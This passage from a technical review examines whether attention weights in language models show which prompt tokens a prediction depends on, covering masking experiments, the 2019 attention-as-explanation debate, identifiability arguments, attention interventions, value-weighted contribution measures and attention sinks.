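| Everything except stopwords | 24.62 | 23.09 | 23.69 |
| Everything except template | 18.51 | 16.64 | 15.51 |
| Only content | 17.51 | 17.78 | 16.64 |
| Only template | 25.42 | 25.11 | 25.56 |

Models again did better with the content masked than with the template masked, by 7 to 10 points in these three. The paper reports no score for the unmasked prompt, so we can't tell whether masking the content lowered the score.

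This test also has no passages, and its only content is the demonstration question, which may be a dozen words long. A single TriviaQA passage in Sun and colleagues' prompts is more than twice as long as all the content in one of the classification prompts. It is an open question whether a few template tokens could store what matters in a text that long, since a summary can identify the topic as sports without including where an answer appeared in the passage.

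In translation from English to French, German and Danish, the template again mattered more. Llama 7B's BLEU score for French was 35.4 with the English sentences of the demonstrations masked and 31.1 with the template masked. When the query could attend only to the English content words and the French translations, the score was 11.8. There is again no unmasked score for comparison.

### A passage the model must read

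Masking has a much larger effect when the passage contains the answer to the current question. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions about passages. In each prompt, the passage came first, then the question, then four options. They blocked only the attention from the options to the passage.

When the answer options could not attend to the passage, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RACE-M, the middle-school part of the RACE exams, fell from 77.65% to 51.95%, where guessing would give 25%. The question and the final position could still attend to the whole passage, but to avoid this drop, the options also had to attend to it before the final position attended to them. For demonstration content, by contrast, models hardly needed the direct link from the query.

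Changing the order of the prompt has a similar effect without any mask. When the passage came after the question and the options, the same model scored 47.1% on RACE-M. Each token can read only itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors of the options are finished before the passage begins. If $C$ is the passage, $Q$ the question and $O$ the options, the vectors at the options depend on

$$h_O = f(C, Q, O) \quad \text{(passage first)}, \qquad h_O = f(Q, O) \quad \text{(passage last)}$$

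An option's vectors can represent whether the passage supports it only if the passage comes before the options. If the passage comes last, the vectors represent only what the option means given the question, and all the comparing has to happen at the final position, which can attend to both the options and the passage.

Ok and Lee call this a "single-step bottleneck", which is slightly misleading because the final position can attend to both texts in every layer of the model. The bottleneck is a single position with many steps. They point out that a good enough model could compare everything there, but current models evidently don't, since accuracy averaged over all 21 models and four datasets was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last.

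They tested two other explanations for the gap. One was that models forget the options while reading a long passage, but the models could repeat the options slightly more accurately when the passage came last (94.7% against 93.5%). The other was that models are unfamiliar with this order. Five demonstrations in that order raised average accuracy only to 57.6%, so unfamiliarity probably explains little of the gap.

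Repeating the options after the passage raised the average by 8.2 points, as we would expect if tokens in the second copy can attend to the passage and those in the first could not. This result is useful support because the test changes only the prompt and doesn't interfere with the model's attention. The problem also occurs in larger commercial models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with it last, and asking it to reason step by step cut the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0. The reasoning steps come after both the passage and the options, so the model can compare the two as it generates them.

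### When the mask itself does the damage

The same study also contains good evidence that masking can break a model in ways unrelated to the passage. Ok and Lee's scores for individual models show that the drop from masking is not consistent across model families, although they describe the average drop, 26.8 points, as consistent. The table gives averages calculated from the individual scores.

| Family | Points lost when options cannot read the passage | Points lost when the passage comes last |
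|---|---|---|
| Llama (6 models) | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Gemma (4 models) | 11.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen (11 models) | 40.1 | 15.7 |

If the explanation is right, masking should lower performance about as much as reordering, or slightly less, because the question tokens can still attend to the passage and pass some information on to the options. The two drops were about equal in the Llama and Gemma models, but in the Qwen models masking lowered performance more than twice as much as reordering.

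The clearest case is SciQ, a set of science questions that models can often answer without the passage. Qwen2.5-3B scored 97.8% normally, about 93% with the passage last, and 24.5% with the mask, which is no better than guessing. If the mask had only withheld the passage, the model should have stayed near 93%. Eight of the 11 Qwen models scored between 24% and 32% with the mask, although none scored below 69% with the passage last.

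One possible cause is the loss of an attention sink, a token that normally absorbs excess attention. Llama and Gemma prompts usually begin with a special start token, which stays visible when the passage is masked. Qwen prompts usually have no such token, so the mask may have cut the options off from the tokens that serve as sinks. Ok and Lee did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the mask created a pattern of attention that never occurs in normal use, and the model's output became useless.

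Llama-3.1-8B shows no sign of this problem. It scored 89.9% on SciQ with the mask and 91.8% with the passage last, so it probably lost 26 points on RACE-M because its answers there depend on the passage.

Some of the demonstration experiments may have broken models in a similar way. When the query could attend only to the labels, the instruction and the content, Llama 2 7B got 0.9% right in the news task. The task has four possible topics, so random guessing would give about 25%, and the model got 50.2% with no demonstrations. A model that only lacked information about the topics would not score so far below chance, so it presumably wrote something other than a topic. Scores like this show that the mask disrupted the output, but they don't show which information was missing.

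### Masking a long instruction

Masking can check an impression from an attention plot if both cover the same tokens. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* used masking to test whether Gemma 2 2B depended on its instruction of about 1,850 tokens. The model had to mark online comments with labels such as "insult" and "threat". GEPA, an automatic method, had written the instruction by repeatedly revising a shorter one and keeping the versions that scored well.

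The attention plot described earlier showed little attention on the criteria for each label, so someone who trusted it might delete them. When the researchers masked the entire long instruction, accuracy fell slightly below its level with the original short instruction, so the model did depend on the long one. But because this mask covered the whole instruction, we can't tell from the result whether the little attention on the criteria made a difference. Testing that would require masking only the criteria.

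Masking also does not show what the model gets from the text it depends on. The optimised instruction raised the model's score by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the labels had to be in a prescribed order, but by only 0.05 when any order counted as correct. About 85% of the improvement came from putting the labels in the prescribed order, not from choosing better labels. The masking result alone would also have fit the conclusion that the instruction taught the model to recognise insults.

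The study also includes a placebo, a prompt padded with useless text to the same length. Padding changed the model's internal vectors in broadly the same ways as useful instructions did, but it lowered performance. Masking experiments need a similar control, because masking any tokens in the same quantity might lower performance. Researchers can mask an equal number of other tokens, as the label-word study did with words that were not labels, or let the query read equal numbers of each type, as Bai and colleagues did.

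### Masks for a demonstration passage

In Sun and colleagues' TriviaQA prompts, blocking the query's access to the demonstration passages would test the direct route that their attention scores measure. The classification results suggest that performance would drop only slightly. A small drop would confirm that the query hardly needs direct access to the passages, but it would not show whether the query uses information from them indirectly, through the demonstration questions and answers.

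Blocking every later token from attending to the passages would also stop information in them from reaching the prediction through intermediate tokens. If accuracy stayed about the same, this would be strong evidence that the model does not need the passages in those prompts.

A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because masking can't show whether the model needs the passage's content or just some text in that position. The long-context Llama did much worse when the demonstrations had no passages, but random text in their place completely restored its score. For this model, a full mask might lower accuracy just because the slot appears empty, even if the words in it are of no use. Replacing the passage with random text can show which of the two the model needs.

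Researchers could learn more by combining the two methods. They could apply the same mask to prompts with real passages and to prompts with random ones, then compare how much the loss rises. If it rises equally in both cases, the information the mask blocks probably has little to do with what the passage says. If it rises more with real passages, the model is using something in their content, even if the final position gives them little attention.

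## Changing the attention weights to see whether the prediction changes

Researchers can change a model's attention weights, leave the text and the rest of the model alone, and see whether the prediction changes. They can set chosen weights to zero, which is called masking, or move the weights to other tokens. In 2019 two teams tried this kind of test on small text classifiers and concluded that attention is a poor guide to what a model uses. Another team disputed part of that conclusion, and researchers have since debated the same question about language models.

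### Shuffled weights and very different weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, meaning that they show what actually produced it. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

Their main models read a text with an LSTM, a network that goes through the words one by one (here in both directions) and builds a vector for each. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a last step turns the average into a prediction. The tasks were seven two-way classifications, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, as well as question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

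One comparison measure was the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which is how much the output changes when a word is deleted. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Cells with two numbers show one for each class.

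| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, no LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on roughly two thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance. Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which lowers τ. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. Agreement was also much better in models without the LSTM, which process each word separately. In an LSTM, the vector at one word can hold information about any other word, so a high weight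 on "was" may be a weight on something said earlier.

Next they shuffled each text's weights 100 times at random, and finally they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave nearly the same output. In essence, the search solves

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

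Here $\alpha$ are the original weights and $\tilde\alpha$ are the new ones. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the two sets differ, from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. TVD is the difference between the predicted probabilities. The value of $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01, a confident "negative". Shuffling the weights of this review changed the output by a median of 0.006. For many other texts, the search also found weights whose JSD from the originals was close to the maximum. The clearest exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Moving the attention did change the prediction for them, probably because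 it depends on a few telling words.

The arithmetic of a two-way classifier makes such results easy to get. Its output depends on the weights only through one number:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big)$$

where $s_t$ is the score that the last step would give the vector at word $t$ alone, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Suppose the LSTM has spread the tone of a bad review over all its vectors, so that every $s_t$ lies between −4.8 and −4.4. Then any weights at all give an output between 0.008 and 0.012. Attention truly makes no difference here, and a picture of the weights would mislead. If the scores vary widely, the weights do matter, but there are still many ways to reach the same sum. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and new weights have to satisfy only two equations: they must add up to 1 and give the same total score. The search succeeds in both situations,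 though only the one with nearly equal scores shows that the model didn't depend on where it attended.

### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a less demanding claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their effect on the decision, whatever those vectors contain. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into 10 topics and predicted the ratings in film, Yelp and Amazon reviews from 5 or 10 options. Some models attended to whole sentences and others to single words. To remove an item, they masked it in the last attention layer.

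Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near ties. But in the main models, which attended to sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the final decision in only about 9 to 14% of cases. That is surprisingly few, since these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to work with. Part of the reason is that sentences can be redundant. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic.

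Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one by one until the decision changed, which should take fewer removals with a better ranking. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and with ranking by the product of weight and gradient, which is close to the saliency score that Sun and colleagues used. In each of the 16 models with an LSTM-like or convolutional encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

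Attention still added some information. When the test removed only one item, removing the top item by attention changed more decisions than removing the top item by gradient in 14 of the 24 models. Removing the top item by the product of the two changed more decisions than removing attention's top item or a random one in every model. In models with no encoder to mix the words, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which seems right.

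In models that attended to hundreds of words, the researchers often had to remove many items with tiny weights before the decision changed. In those cases, the few words with large weights were not the reason for the decision. The many small weights that a demonstration passage usually receives can evidently matter as a group.

### The reply and the trained adversaries

Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019) found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the search for other weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text, so there may be no single model that would produce all these alternatives. Even if there were, attention could still provide "an explanation; not *the* explanation", because the model still used its own weights to reach the prediction,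 even if other weights would have led to the same one.

They began by checking whether the tasks needed attention at all. They retrained the classifiers with uniform weights, so that every word counted equally. They also trained adversaries, which are complete models that try to match the original's predictions on all texts while attending elsewhere. For each text, the training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

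where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ the original model, and KL another measure of the difference between two sets of weights. A larger $\lambda$ rewards the adversary more for moving its attention. The table gives F1 scores, with the adversary's average JSD from the original in brackets.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 (0.41) |
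| Anaemia, acute or chronic | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 (0.48) |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 (0.41) |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 (0.51) |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | |

Uniform weights did almost as well as learned ones on both news-style tasks in the last two rows, so it is not surprising that shuffled weights also work there. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

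On the other four tasks, the adversaries performed as well as the original models despite very different attention. On IMDB, the F1 score was still 0.905 when the JSD reached 0.62, close to the maximum. Diabetes was harder to manipulate, and F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.65, slightly below the score with uniform attention. The trained adversaries generally could not match the original predictions as closely as Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search did, so that search overstated how freely a model can change its attention.

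As another baseline, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained each classifier from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. On SST, the weights were similar each time. For patients without diabetes, they varied considerably, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

In their last test, they gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation, and forced it to use them. These are the simpler model's F1 scores.

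| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than weights it had learned itself, so they do pick out informative words. Most of the adversaries' weights were useless to it. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the two kinds of weights are not equally good explanations, but the test can't quite show that. An adversary may attend to "was" because its LSTM has already carried information about "waste" to that position. The simple model receives only the word "was", which is uninformative. In that case, the adversary's weights would accurately show which positions it got its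 information from, even though they would be a poor guide to which words are informative.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "explanation". An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A convincing but unfaithful explanation of that prediction may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge will trust it. People cannot test faithfulness by checking whether a heat map looks sensible, because a map that highlights "waste" in a bad review looks right whether or not the model used the word.

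No one can observe a model's "reasoning" directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on some assumption about that reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three in the literature. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it gives similar outputs. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently, which makes it reasonable to delete the top-ranked words and see how the output changes.

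The trained adversaries are evidence against faithfulness only under the assumption about two models, which is doubtful. An adversary has different parameters and may well compute the same answer in a different way, in which case both models' attention weights could be faithful, each to its own model. The deletion tests rely on the assumption of independence, which can fail, as the redundant sentences about sport show.

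Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simplifies and someone can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. The 2019 results fit this view quite well. Attention was a fair guide when no encoder had mixed information between the words and for patients with diabetes, but a poor one for baseball and hockey posts.

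### The formal argument

One can prove without an experiment that different attention weights would often give a head the same output. For example, if three tokens have the one-dimensional value vectors 1, 0 and −1, the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give an output of 0.2, and so do the weights 0.2, 0.8 and 0.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, give the general result. Suppose a position can read $n$ tokens and each value vector contains $d_v$ numbers. New weights leave the head's output unchanged if they satisfy $d_v$ equations, and one more makes them add up to 1. This leaves at least

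$$n - d_v - 1$$

independent directions in which the weights can move. In BERT, the transformer they studied, $d_v$ is 64, so the weights stop being unique once a text is longer than 65 tokens. In Mistral it is 128, and Sun and colleagues' prompts ran to well over a thousand tokens. The proof doesn't say how far the weights can move, though. No weight may drop below zero, and when one token already has nearly all the weight there may be little room.

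Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that does not affect the output. They call the rest "effective attention". In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks at a marker that separates sentences, but this peak disappears in effective attention.

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out a gap in the proof. A head computes its weights from query and key vectors of limited length, so it can't produce every table of weights that would give the right output. They conclude that the weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues thought, but still not unique.

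Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, go further and call the formal arguments against attention incorrect. In their view, a faithful explanation must support a statement such as "had the weights been different, the prediction would have been different". Raw weights cannot support such a statement if many sets of them give the same output. They therefore define "efficient attention", a single representative of all the sets of weights that produce the same output. It resembles effective attention, but its weights must also add up to 1. They claim that these weights are never negative, which would let people read them as shares, like ordinary attention weights.

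That claim is false, and the three tokens above are enough to show it. Let the raw weights be 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which give an output of 0.97. Adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights changes neither their sum nor the output, so efficient attention removes the part that lies in this direction:

$$(0.98,\ 0.01,\ 0.01) - \frac{0.97}{6}\,(1,\ -2,\ 1) \approx (0.82,\ 0.33,\ -0.15)$$

The new weights add up to 1 and still give 0.97, but one of them is negative. They are also an odd measure of importance, because the middle token's weight rose from 0.01 to 0.33 even though its value is 0, so it contributes nothing whatever its weight.

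Their experiments used the same kind of small classifier as the 2019 papers, on four of the same datasets. Replacing raw attention with efficient attention left the predictions almost unchanged, as the algebra guarantees. To show that different efficient attention leads to different predictions, they replaced every weight $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$. But in a text of 179 tokens, these new weights add up to 178 instead of 1, so the last step of the model receives a vector far larger than any it received in training. Its prediction would probably change regardless of what the original weights meant.

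Naim and Asher are right that non-unique weights do not make attention irrelevant. But efficient attention still does not explain the prediction, because it depends only on the head's output and the value vectors. It expresses that output in another form and adds no evidence about which tokens the prediction depended on.

### What carries over to language models

The 2019 classifiers had one attention layer, or two in Serrano and Smith's main models (over words, then over sentences). All the information about the text passed through the last attention layer before the model produced its answer. A language model has dozens of layers with many heads in each, and every layer adds its result to the vector already at that position instead of replacing it, so information can bypass any particular head. Changing one head's weights may not change the prediction, because other heads do the same job.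 A result like Jain and Wallace's would therefore be even easier to get in a language model.

Changing the attention weights in a lower layer also changes the vectors passed to the next layer, and therefore the queries, keys and attention weights there. The 2019 experiments did not have this complication because they changed the weights at the last step, after the model had computed everything else.

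A difference between the tasks suggests the opposite. A two-way classifier reduces a whole text to one number, but a language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Moving a head's attention from "flood" to "two years later" in the museum passage may well change the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that even among Jain and Wallace's tasks, randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output on the CNN questions, where the model picks a name from the article. Serrano and Smith warn that in a language model almost any change might alter the chosen word, so a changed word would no longer indicate that the removed item was important.

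The problem of mixed vectors carries over from the LSTM classifiers. Brunner and colleagues found that BERT mixes information from the surrounding words into each token's vector, more so in higher layers, although the original word usually remains the largest single contributor. Attention to a position in a high layer is therefore attention to a mixture. The masking experiments on prompts showed a strong form of this mixing, in which template words took the place of whole demonstration texts.

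### Pushing a language model's attention towards function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention in language models directly. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks each gather information from nearby words and pass it on. If so, making a model attend to them more might help it use earlier text. They tested models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two sizes of Llama 3.2.

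The intervention adds a number $\delta$ to the scaled dot product of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. In a head that gives function tokens a total share $F$ of its attention, the weight on each of them becomes

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{e^{\delta}\,\alpha_j}{1 + (e^{\delta} - 1)\,F}$$

Dangal and Shakya report that raising $\delta$ to 2, the highest value they tried, increased attention to function tokens five positions back by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama. But GPT-2 and the smaller Llama showed no significant benefit, and the larger Llama got worse. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90, for an overall change of about zero. They conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but does not drive it.

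The test is a good idea because it checks that attention has moved before measuring whether anything else has changed. But the check is weak because it covers only a distance of five tokens, while the conclusion relies mainly on distances of 40 to 90.

The size of the shift is also puzzling. With $\delta = 2$, $e^{\delta}$ is about 7.4. If a head gives function tokens 30% of its attention, each one's weight should become 2.5 times as large by the formula. (The formula is exact only while the scores stay the same, as they do in the first layer.) A rise of only 16 to 24% would require function tokens to have had about 80% of the attention already, which is unlikely because the first token usually takes a large share. OPT's starting figure for function tokens, 0.0113, is the same as its average for *all* tokens at that distance. The researchers may have averaged over all tokens by mistake. If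 so, the real shift was probably much larger than they report.

It is also unclear what outcome the experiment measured. The paper reports changes in "degradation", but its only formula for that word measures how attention falls with distance. If this experiment also measured attention, we can learn little about predictions from the result.

The data are also limited. The experiments used only two random seeds for each Llama model. In the larger model, the weakest intervention, $\delta = 0.1$, did the most harm (5 points), which looks more like noise than an effect of attention. For OPT, three distances had p-values below 0.05, the smallest being 0.003, but chance alone would produce a few such results across about 17 distances and several strengths.

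If the null result holds up, it would show that more attention to function tokens doesn't help, but the existing attention to them could still matter. Training has already adjusted the model until small changes to its parameters bring little improvement, so a small increase in attention should have almost no effect on average, even in a model that relies heavily on these tokens. Reducing the attention would be a better test of whether the model relies on them.

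Dangal and Shakya also inserted commas between words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80, inserting a comma at a likely clause boundary lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while inserting a random content word lowered it by 0.029. They infer that function tokens help through what their vectors contain and not through the attention they receive. But they chose the positions for the commas and placed the content words at random, so position could explain the difference. And a comma's content can reach a later token only if some head attends to the comma, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

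The final experiment tested whether models whose attention falls more with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each prompt had four similar facts with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Model | Attention lost from distance 5 to 80 | Right name first at distance 10 | Right name first at distance 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
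| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

By 80 tokens, Llama has lost more attention than OPT and retrieves worse, and GPT-2 has lost the most and retrieves worst. This is the order attention loss would predict, contrary to the paper's claim about Llama and OPT. With 200 trials per cell, the gap between 58.5% and 84.0% is far too large to be chance, but three models that differ in size, design and training can't show that attention is the cause.

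The rows give better evidence for Dangal and Shakya's view than the columns do. As the distance grows from 10 to 80 tokens, both larger models attend less to each distant token but retrieve the right name more often. This evidence also has a possible confound, because greater distance put more filler between the competing facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

### Three claims about attention

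*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that neither side of the debate has definitive theoretical support. The debate has lasted so long partly because the two sides often defend different claims.

Attention weights do not reliably show which tokens mattered to a prediction, so the strongest claim about them, that they are a faithful explanation, is wrong as a general rule. In the 2019 classifiers, the item with the highest weight often made no difference to the decision, while many items with small weights often made a difference together. The claim may still hold for a particular model and task, but a researcher has to show that first.

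Wiegreffe and Pinter defend a weaker claim, that attention is one of several possible explanations. Finding other weights that give the same output doesn't refute this claim. Even on this view, though, low attention weights alone can't show that a passage is irrelevant if weights favouring it could have produced the same prediction. And if "explanation" means only a plausible story, the claim doesn't concern what the model used.

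The most modest claim is that attention patterns can suggest hypotheses, but only an intervention can confirm them. Kadem and Zheng (2026) take this position in their review of the field, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Serrano and Smith's results give it some support, because removing the most attended item nearly always had more effect than removing a random one.

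Attention scores are not always useful for predicting whether a model will follow an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that was told to avoid a certain word but sometimes wrote it anyway. When the model was strongly inclined to use the word, its average attention to the word's mention in the instruction was 0.011 when it wrote the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. Its average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

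## What an attended token contributes: value vectors and attention sinks

A large attention weight on a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to a head's output. Two tokens' value vectors can also cancel out if they point in opposite directions. Attention and contribution differ most for the first token of a prompt, which often gets more than half of a head's attention but contributes little. This affects how to read the instruction's high score in the passage study.

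### Weighting attention by the length of the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed an early correction. After a head has computed its weighted sum, the model multiplies the result by another learned matrix, $W^O$. Because this step is linear, one can apply it to each token's value vector first and add up afterwards:

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, \tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = v_j W^O$$

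Kobayashi and colleagues score a token by the length of what it adds, $\alpha_{ij}\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert$, instead of by $\alpha_{ij}$ alone.

They tested the corrected score on BERT with 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. BERT attends heavily to the separator token after each paragraph, although changing the weights on it hardly affects the model's predictions. The more attention a head gave the separator, the shorter the separator's vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the product of weight and length stayed small, which explains why the weights matter so little. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06.

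BERT also discounts common words by giving them shorter vectors (the rank correlation between rarity and vector length is 0.75). Attention weights do not reveal this, because they are almost uncorrelated with how common a word is (0.06).

A second test used a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, Kobayashi and colleagues picked the German word with the highest score and compared the pairs with a human-made alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 with attention weights and 25.0 with the corrected score. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5 and 60.4, so the choice of layer mattered far more than the correction. The test measures agreement with human judgement about which words correspond, and does not directly show which words the model relied on.

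### Adding direction

The length of a vector doesn't show whether it reinforces the output or works against it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone add direction by asking how much of the output each token supplies. Taking the dot product of both sides of the sum above with $o_i$, and dividing by $\lVert o_i \rVert^2$, gives terms that add up to 1. Each term is one token's contribution weight:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\; \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\; \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

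The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Here is an example in which each value vector is a single number, so its direction is just its sign.

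| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Question token | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Passage token | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The weighted values add up to an output of 0.63, and dividing each weighted value by that total gives the last column. The first token gets 70% of the attention but slightly reduces the output. The passage token gets half as much attention as the question token but contributes three quarters as much to the output.

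For a layer with many heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone divide each contribution by the combined output of all the heads. The contributions then sum to 1 across all heads and tokens, and a head that outputs almost nothing has little effect on the result. Averaging attention weights instead counts every head equally, including those that output almost nothing.

Contribution weights also have weaknesses. If a layer's value vectors nearly cancel, the output is short and the weights can become huge, such as 20 and −19. The weights also measure only what a token adds along the main direction of the output. Suppose a passage token adds a small component at right angles to everything else, and later layers use that component to choose "flood" over "fire". The token's contribution weight would be close to zero, but a saliency score would reflect its effect because saliency takes the later layers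 into account.

### Do contribution weights find the tokens a model needs?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, on maths problems and educational web pages. They ranked tokens by four measures: attention weight, weight times length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight. They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer. If a measure is good, zeroing its top tokens should make the model much worse at predicting the text, and zeroing its bottom tokens should make it barely worse.

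Contribution weights did best in almost every case, and plain attention generally did worst. Adding direction improved the results most. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on several standard tests, including reading-comprehension questions, also stayed high longest when contribution weights were used to choose what to remove. The comparison did not include saliency scores, which would have been the most interesting alternative.

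The main tests protected attention sinks from removal. Without that protection, removing the most attended tokens made the models collapse immediately. Cunningham and Muça Cirone regard this as a failure of attention weights, which "erroneously" rank sinks as the most critical tokens. But their test is meant to reward a measure for finding the tokens whose removal does the most damage, and by that standard attention weights succeeded. The models evidently depend on their sinks, though probably not on the meaning of those words. A token can therefore be important to a model even if its meaning is not, and someone asking which parts of a prompt a model uses is normally asking about meaning.

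They also measured how well each factor predicts the contribution weight in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of variance each factor explains, where 1 is perfect prediction.

| Predictor | All tokens | First token only | All except the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight × length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × direction | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
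| Length × direction | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Over all tokens, the attention weight explains almost none of the variation in contribution, largely because of the first token. Without that token, the weight explains 45% of the variation, which makes it a rough but usable guide, and including direction raises this to 83%. Length, the factor in the 2020 correction, adds much less for the remaining tokens.

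These figures describe single links between two tokens in one head. A component score averages over thousands of such links, and we can't tell from the table whether errors in direction would average out or build up. A high figure also shows only that attention predicts the contribution to a layer's output, not the effect on the model's answer.

### How researchers found attention sinks

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces attention sinks back to papers from 2019, which described them as "null attention" and a "no-op", a programmer's word for an instruction that does nothing. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023. They found that a model limited to a sliding window of recent tokens works well only if it can also attend to the first few tokens of the text.

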